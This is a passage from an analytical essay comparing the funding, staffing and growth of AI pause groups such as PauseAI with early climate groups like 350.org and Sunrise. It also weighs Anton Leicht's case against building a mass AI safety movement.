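Fournes thinks a precise demand makes a movement much harder for outsiders to capture, because members can see when leaders abandon it. This protects the demand better than it protects the choice of targets or tactics. A group could add protection by publishing the names of its large donors, taking each gift as a single unconditional payment, and limiting how much of its budget any one donor supplies. PauseAI would struggle to meet that limit today because it has depended heavily on the Future of Life Institute. A second large donor, even one whose money came from AI shares, might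 make it more independent.

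## Which stage of the climate movement AI pause groups resemble

No stage of the climate movement matches PauseAI and PauseAI US on every measure. By annual spending, each is about the size of the Sunrise Movement in 2017, its first year, and much smaller than 350.org was in 2009. Both are much smaller than one would expect for their age, and both depend on a single donor far more than Sunrise did.

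### The figures in 2026 dollars

The US consumer price index averaged 214.5 in 2009, 245.1 in 2017, 251.1 in 2018, 255.7 in 2019 and 313.7 in 2024. The 2026 average won't be available until the year is over, so the conversions here assume that prices rose 3% a year after 2024, which puts the index at about 333. For example, 350.org's program spending in 2009 becomes $1,378,371 × 333 ÷ 214.5, or $2.14 million in 2026 dollars. An error of a few points in the 2026 index would change the older amounts by about 1%.

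| Group and year | Spending at the time | In 2026 dollars | Paid staff | Years since founding | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350.org, 2008 | not known | not known | not known | 0 | not known |
| 350.org, 2009 | $1.38 million (programs only) | $2.14 million | not known | 1 | not known |
| Sunrise, 2017 | $0.26 million | $0.35 million | About 1 | 0 | At most about 25% |
| Sunrise, 2018 | $0.77 million | $1.03 million | 16 in December | 1 | At most about 25% |
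| Sunrise, 2019 | $4.22 million | $5.50 million | Equivalent of about 35 full-time | 2 | At most about 31% |
| PauseAI, year to mid-2026 | Probably $0.3–0.6 million | The same | Three executives, several country organizers | 3 | 59% |
| PauseAI US, 2025–26 | About $0.3 million a year | $0.3 million | 3 | About 3 | About two-thirds |

Irreplaceable has published no accounts, so it can't be included. One end of the range for PauseAI is the amount it says it needs each year to survive, and the other is the spending rate implied by its June 2026 forecast of when its money would run out.

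The Sunrise shares, about 25% of the charity's gifts in 2014–18 and about 31% in 2016–20, are upper limits. They are calculated as if one donor gave everything listed in the charity's tax returns as coming from large private donors. They are five-year averages and leave out gifts from other charities, so the share in a single year could have been higher. PauseAI's 59% is the Future of Life Institute's share of all donations up to December 2025. The PauseAI US figure compares the institute's $200,000 grant with one year's budget.

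Only two grants are on record for 350.org's first year. The blog The Art of Annihilation lists $100,000 from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, awarded in March 2008, and $40,000 from the Rockefeller Family Fund, together worth about $217,000 in 2026 dollars. Both went to the Sustainable Markets Foundation, apparently the project's fiscal sponsor, which would explain why 350.org has no separate public total for that year. The blog is hostile to 350.org, but the grants are consistent with Bill McKibben's recollection that Rockefeller money arrived at the very start.

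### One measure at a time

PauseAI's spending is closer to Sunrise's in 2018 than to 350.org's in 2009. Even if PauseAI spent $600,000 in the past year, 350.org spent about three and a half times as much on its programs alone.

Comparing total spending since founding leads to a similar conclusion. If Sunrise spent its money evenly through 2018, it had spent about $1.2 million in 2026 dollars by the Pelosi sit-in. PauseAI spent at most about half that in its first three years. If PauseAI US spent roughly what it raised, the two groups together have spent around $1.3 million. That is about as much as Sunrise spent before it became famous, but over a period twice as long and across more than 15 countries.

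The two larger budgets PauseAI has proposed are $1 million and $3.5 million a year. 350.org's 2009 income was between them, at $1.66 million, or $2.58 million in 2026 dollars. The $1 million budget almost equals Sunrise's 2018 spending. The $3.5 million budget is close to 1Sky's 2009 program spending, about $3.8 million in 2026 dollars, but 1Sky is a less encouraging precedent.

By staff numbers, the AI groups are somewhere between Sunrise's first and second years. They employ fewer people per dollar than Sunrise did because Sunrise paid so little. Sunrise's director earned $24,000 in 2018, or about $32,000 in 2026 dollars, while PauseAI US budgeted an average of about $87,000 for each of its three posts. PauseAI US reports more than 50 local groups, more than twice the 25 hubs Sunrise had just before the sit-in. A "local group" may be a weekly meeting or one person with a mailing list, so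 the counts may not be comparable, but PauseAI US doesn't look obviously behind.

PauseAI compares much less favorably with climate groups of the same age. In 2020, when Sunrise was three, it spent at least $8 million in 2026 dollars, more than ten times PauseAI's highest plausible figure. 350.org had just absorbed 1Sky at that age. Donors may have denied PauseAI money it could have used well, or they may have looked at its results and decided not to fund it. The accounts are consistent with both explanations.

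1Sky is the closest climate example of dependence on one funder. It got about half of its launch money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Sunrise started with several small donors, so it could have survived losing any one of them.

### What the climate groups could borrow

Step It Up's six organizers worked in a country that already had a large environmental movement. According to *Climate Shift*, the sociologist Robert Brulle estimated that in 2003 the United States had more than 6,500 national and 20,000 local environmental organizations, with 20 to 30 million members and over $5 billion in annual revenue. The 31 largest groups employed more than 7,000 people. By 2007 Americans had been hearing about global warming for nearly twenty years, and thousands of students were already meeting at Power Shift.

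Extinction risk from AI has been a mainstream subject only since 2023. Polls show wide concern, but the groups that share the pause activists' main fear have few members. Most of the large organizations that have joined in, such as the nurses' union behind Irreplaceable's walkout, came to AI through other causes. Sunrise could recruit from the Sierra Club's circle or the divestment campaigns, but an AI group with Sunrise's 2018 budget would therefore have to find many such supporters itself. Higher public concern partly offsets this, since people may need less persuading once a group reaches them.

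The main scholarly treatment of this difference is Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, which describes the field as an elite-led project, in contrast to the mass movements on climate and animal welfare. In their account, advocates for those causes presented them early on as social problems, while people worried about extreme AI risk treated it as a technical problem with little public salience. They argue that this framing affected who joined the field and how it raised money and sought influence. They find the field most similar to nuclear safety and the open-source internet community, but think it could learn a lot from longer-lived social movements.

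The history of the AI risk field partly explains why AI pause groups are short of members. The field grew out of small intellectual circles interested in transhumanism, rationality and effective giving, and much of its culture developed on one blog, LessWrong. It was also unusually close to the AI industry, with a role that environmentalists never had in the oil business. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first research institutes on AI risk, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

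Campos and Schiff's contrast fits the climate movement of 2019 better than that of 1991. For its first twenty years, American climate philanthropy was an elite project too, built around lawyers and economists. Campos and Schiff also wrote before the polls of 2026, so "low public salience" is now only partly right, because people are worried about AI but most don't yet treat it as a priority.

The AI field today looks much like climate philanthropy in 2005, when the Rockefeller Brothers Fund searched for advocates outside the environmental movement and found only a few small, underfunded groups. Northrop and Bailey describe how the fund spent the next five years making grants, hosting repeated meetings, giving technical help and serving on boards. By 2010, they thought the field had changed dramatically. But the fund was adding allies to a movement that already had millions of members, and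 funders of AI pause work have no such base.

### Did money or growth come first?

PauseAI says more money would let it grow. The climate cases support a weaker version of that claim.

| Effort | Money before the main growth | What grew | Money afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step It Up, 2007 | Almost none | 1,400 events in one day | At least $140,000 for 350.org |
| 1Sky, 2007–10 | $2 million by spring 2008 | A coalition of existing groups | Merged into 350.org |
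| Alliance for Climate Protection, 2008–09 | $88 million raised in 2008 | 2.5 million names, a quarter of the target | Income of $27 million in 2009 |
| 350.org, 2014 | $8.3 million spent in a year | A very large march in New York | Income almost doubled |
| Sunrise, 2018 | About $1 million since launch | From 25 hubs to more than 100 | $8.1 million in 2019 |
| Just Stop Oil, 2022 | Over $1 million in seed funding | A national campaign of disruption | $6.3 million spent by mid-2024 |
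| PauseAI, 2025–26 | One grant of about $500,000 | London marches, from 300 people to between several hundred and 1,000 | not known |

Groups usually got a fairly small sum first, which paid for a core team, and larger grants after they had done something impressive. 350.org got its $140,000 from the two Rockefeller funds in 2008. US foundations gave $897 million to climate causes that year, according to Osuri, so the two grants made up about one dollar in every 6,400.

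350.org's later accounts show the same order. In the year to September 2014 it took in $5.8 million and spent $8.3 million, according to the tax return in Civic Intelligence, so it was running down its savings. The People's Climate March, which it helped to organize, drew hundreds of thousands of people in New York nine days before that financial year ended. The next year its income rose to $11.3 million. About $2.2 million of the $5.5 million increase came from pledges and grants that donors had not yet paid. The divestment campaign was growing too, so the increase can't all be attributed to the march.

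350.org took the same risk in 2019, with worse results. It raised its spending from $16.4 million to $25.4 million, partly to support the youth climate strikes, but its income fell short of expectations and its net assets dropped from $13.9 million to $3.3 million. The strikes were enormous, so even a large surge in a movement doesn't reliably bring an organization enough income to cover what it spent on it.

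Growth can also produce small donors. 350.org's *2012 Annual Report* describes a man who gave to its annual appeal that December. He had helped organize Step It Up's event in Delaware five years earlier and had taken part in other actions since. Paying for an organizer would take many donors like him, but they are less likely than a foundation to change strategy all at once.

Funding was least effective when a large amount arrived before there was much for new people to join, as with the Alliance for Climate Protection's advertising. Research by the sociologist Damon Centola, which da Rui and Fournes cite, may explain why. He found that people take up demanding or controversial commitments after repeated contact with several people they trust. Advertising can get someone to sign a petition, but it is a poor substitute for having friends who are already going to a march.

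Just Stop Oil is the best case for funding a group from the start, but its organizers already had a tested method. The attention it received came from the disruption itself, a tactic PauseAI has ruled out.

No case here matches Fournes's forecast that ten times the resources would give PauseAI a large and effective movement within two years. Sunrise's spending rose about fivefold from 2018 to 2019, but only after its hubs had multiplied, and no surge comparable to the first followed. The evidence suggests that PauseAI could make good use of enough money to keep its core team and hire several organizers, but it is much weaker evidence of what a further $2 million would do.

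### The groups that few people remember

This comparison rests mostly on groups that became famous. People rarely write histories of campaigns that had, say, a $100,000 grant and six graduates and folded after a year. U.S. Climate Plan, which Evan Weber ran before Sunrise, is a rare documented example of a small group that achieved little on its own, and it is documented only because Sunrise later took over its legal entity.

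A list drawn up before the outcome was known partly avoids the bias of looking only at groups that succeeded. In November 2010, Northrop and Bailey named four new organizations devoted solely to grassroots pressure on climate change: the Alliance for Climate Protection, 1Sky, the Energy Action Coalition and 350.org. Only 350.org went on to lead global protests. In 2009, it had half the income of 1Sky and one-sixteenth that of the Alliance and its political arm combined. On this very short list, early income was a poor predictor of which group would last.

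The list is itself biased toward groups that had already raised money, since a foundation's staff will mostly have heard of those. The true success rate of new groups is therefore probably below one in four. Sunrise spent about $1.2 million in 2026 dollars before its breakthrough. If one in four groups with that budget succeeds, each success would cost donors about $5 million on average. If one in ten succeeds, the cost would be about $12 million, still less than half of what Beyond Coal once spent in a year.

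The Rockefeller Brothers Fund spent $38.5 million on global warming between 2005 and 2010, aiming for a federal climate law and a strong global treaty. It got neither, despite being patient and well connected. Northrop and Bailey wrote that they were "very far from where we want to be", though many of the individual grants had achieved their aims. PauseAI also needs a treaty to get what it demands, and it could meet every target for chapters and volunteers without getting one.

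### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that expanding the movement would probably do harm, even from the point of view of the people who fear AI most.

Leicht starts from the fact that most public support for regulating AI has little to do with losing control of superintelligence. A mass movement would have to use very simple claims to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology in general. Such people commit to a specific demand and judge the movement by it. But as the technology changes, experts keep changing their minds about which AI policies are useful. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending an unworkable proposal, and its members might see any change to it as betrayal.

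Leicht expects the movement to drift toward causes that offer visible wins, especially as the 2028 elections approach, and expects politicians to satisfy it with laws that do little for safety. Leicht's reason is that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths.

Two further objections concern harm to people outside the protest groups. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thinks public opposition carried weight because it looked spontaneous. If officials learned that AI safety donors had built a movement, they could dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured too. And since many outsiders can't tell AI safety groups apart, protesters' mistakes would also hurt the credibility of researchers and lobbyists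 funded by the same people.

Later events have supported parts of this argument. Irreplaceable recruits people over electric bills and layoffs, and many of PauseAI's Australian recruits are concerned about issues other than extinction. Guilt by association is also a real risk. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by an activist, and Transformer reported that the person was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but a reader who saw only the headline would have concluded that AI protesters are dangerous.

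The objection about changing demands is weaker than it looks. The details of a safety law do change, but pause groups can update the demand to "stop here until it is safe" as the technology advances, and they have done so. The history of 350.org also suggests that movements can change course. It campaigned for a treaty, then against a pipeline, then for divestment, and grew throughout. Its supporters seem to have cared more about the aim than about any one policy. Such a change would be harder for PauseAI because it is named after its policy. Da Rui and Fournes write that they would back a better approach than a pause if one emerged, but it isn't obvious that their members would follow.

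Politicians don't seem to discount funded movements as heavily as Leicht fears, either. Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, conservative groups that backed Tea Party activists, and their sister foundations spent about $29 million on all their causes in 2009, according to figures in *Climate Shift*. Democrats often called the Tea Party artificial, but senators still worried about it because the people at the town halls could vote.

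Leicht's worry about capture is more persuasive. A critic quoted in the discussion of PauseAI's appeal went further, warning that companies might co-opt mass public anger to entrench themselves. The critic's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US railroad regulator often accused of serving the railroads. Others answered that any regulation carries this danger, however it comes about, though private negotiation may give opponents less to co-opt.

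PauseAI's defense is a clear demand and a central organization that can expel chapters. It can also draw on people who recognize sham commitments because they have seen them before, a skill that an organization can't easily buy. When a volunteer in Australia proposed ethical investment guidelines that covered AI risk, a colleague from another chapter who had a background in climate work warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham version, and cited cases of greenwashing. This is one anecdote from one meeting.

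The strongest reply came from a commenter at CeSIA, the French AI safety organization, who thought a public movement on AI was unavoidable and the only question was which risk it would focus on. So far this looks right, since people are already protesting about data centers and jobs, whether or not AI safety donors help. Leicht advised those donors to dissociate themselves from movement-building. If they do so now, the movement will probably still exist, but fewer people in it will care about catastrophic risk.

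### A different kind of movement

Leicht instead proposed a mixture of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular grievance, and gave the example of Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could campaign on copyright and workers on automation. Such groups are harder to capture because they want something specific, and a mistake by one reflects less on AI safety as a whole.

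*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate, reaches a related conclusion. The author regrets that climate advocates spent years on graphs, technical terms and fear, which often led people to deny the problem or feel helpless, when more personal arguments worked better. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% named job loss as a concern and 27% named rogue AI, the lowest of the options. But the author favors a broad movement and calls its absence the gap most worth filling.

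Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggested to Transformer that the different camps could meet regularly and look for a shared aim. Rogers argued that the climate movement survived its many quarrels because nearly everyone in it wanted to slow global heating. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety in 2021, expected passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem to overwhelm such an alliance, and gave arguments about data centers' water use as an example.

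The climate movement's record suggests that narrow campaigns are the better way to win narrow goals. The Beyond Coal campaign closed coal plants with help from Walmart's lawyers, who only wanted cheaper power. Turning narrow AI victories into a pause would be difficult. Each plant closure cut emissions regardless of why people supported it, but a copyright law or a rule on children's chatbots may not slow the race toward superintelligence at all. Parents who win such a rule also have no particular reason to stay for the next campaign. Narrow groups could train organizers and build trust with officials, but someone would still have to make the case about extinction risk.

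### Paying now, with less time

PauseAI's case for funding begins with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told the group's conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think many politicians are like her. Briefings have convinced them, but acting has a downside for them and inaction has none. More briefings won't change that, but voters might if they write, turn up and seem likely to remember what the politicians did.

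Five conditions have been proposed for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among experts, political will in several major powers, a treaty design that is ready to use, and the ability to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI's work is aimed at the public mandate, political will and the ability to exploit a crisis. A group can't hire and train organizers in the week after a disaster, so donations made after the crisis would come too late. Early money is also worth more because each organizer can train others.

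Sunrise's preparations before the Pelosi sit-in support the point about readiness, and *Notes from the other existential risk* adds evidence from disasters. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change in proportion to the damage. The essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas at the same time. By that account, a shocking AI incident would achieve little unless someone kept up the pressure after news coverage faded.

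The CeSIA commenter offered the counterexample that the US government had banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that officials sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that another executive can undo such a decision overnight. This is a fair answer for a treaty that has to last decades, but it is less persuasive to people who think the dangerous period will be over in three years, since a quick order from the right official might then be enough.

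Short timelines complicate the whole comparison. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took twenty years from its founding committee to the 1807 act, and slavery itself lasted about three decades longer. Sunrise moved much faster, but more than five years still passed between its launch and the 2022 climate spending law, which subsidized clean energy but didn't ban burning coal. Irreplaceable has given itself less than three and a half years to win binding federal rules.

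The essay suggests that AI pause groups could make progress faster than the climate movement did because a pause would require far fewer people to change what they do. Climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen states matter for advanced AI. But pause groups oppose a technology that some people promise will cure cancer, a claim never made for fossil fuels, and climate advocates had decades to build a scientific consensus.

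Believing that time is short is a reason for donors not to wait and see which groups succeed. The Packard Foundation's first listed grants to Sunrise came more than a year after the sit-in. If AI safety donors wait for a similar breakthrough and then take as long to respond, they will have used up much of the time that many pause activists think is left. But the belief doesn't by itself favor funding PauseAI over a lobbyist, because it makes every slow method less attractive, and training organizers is slow.
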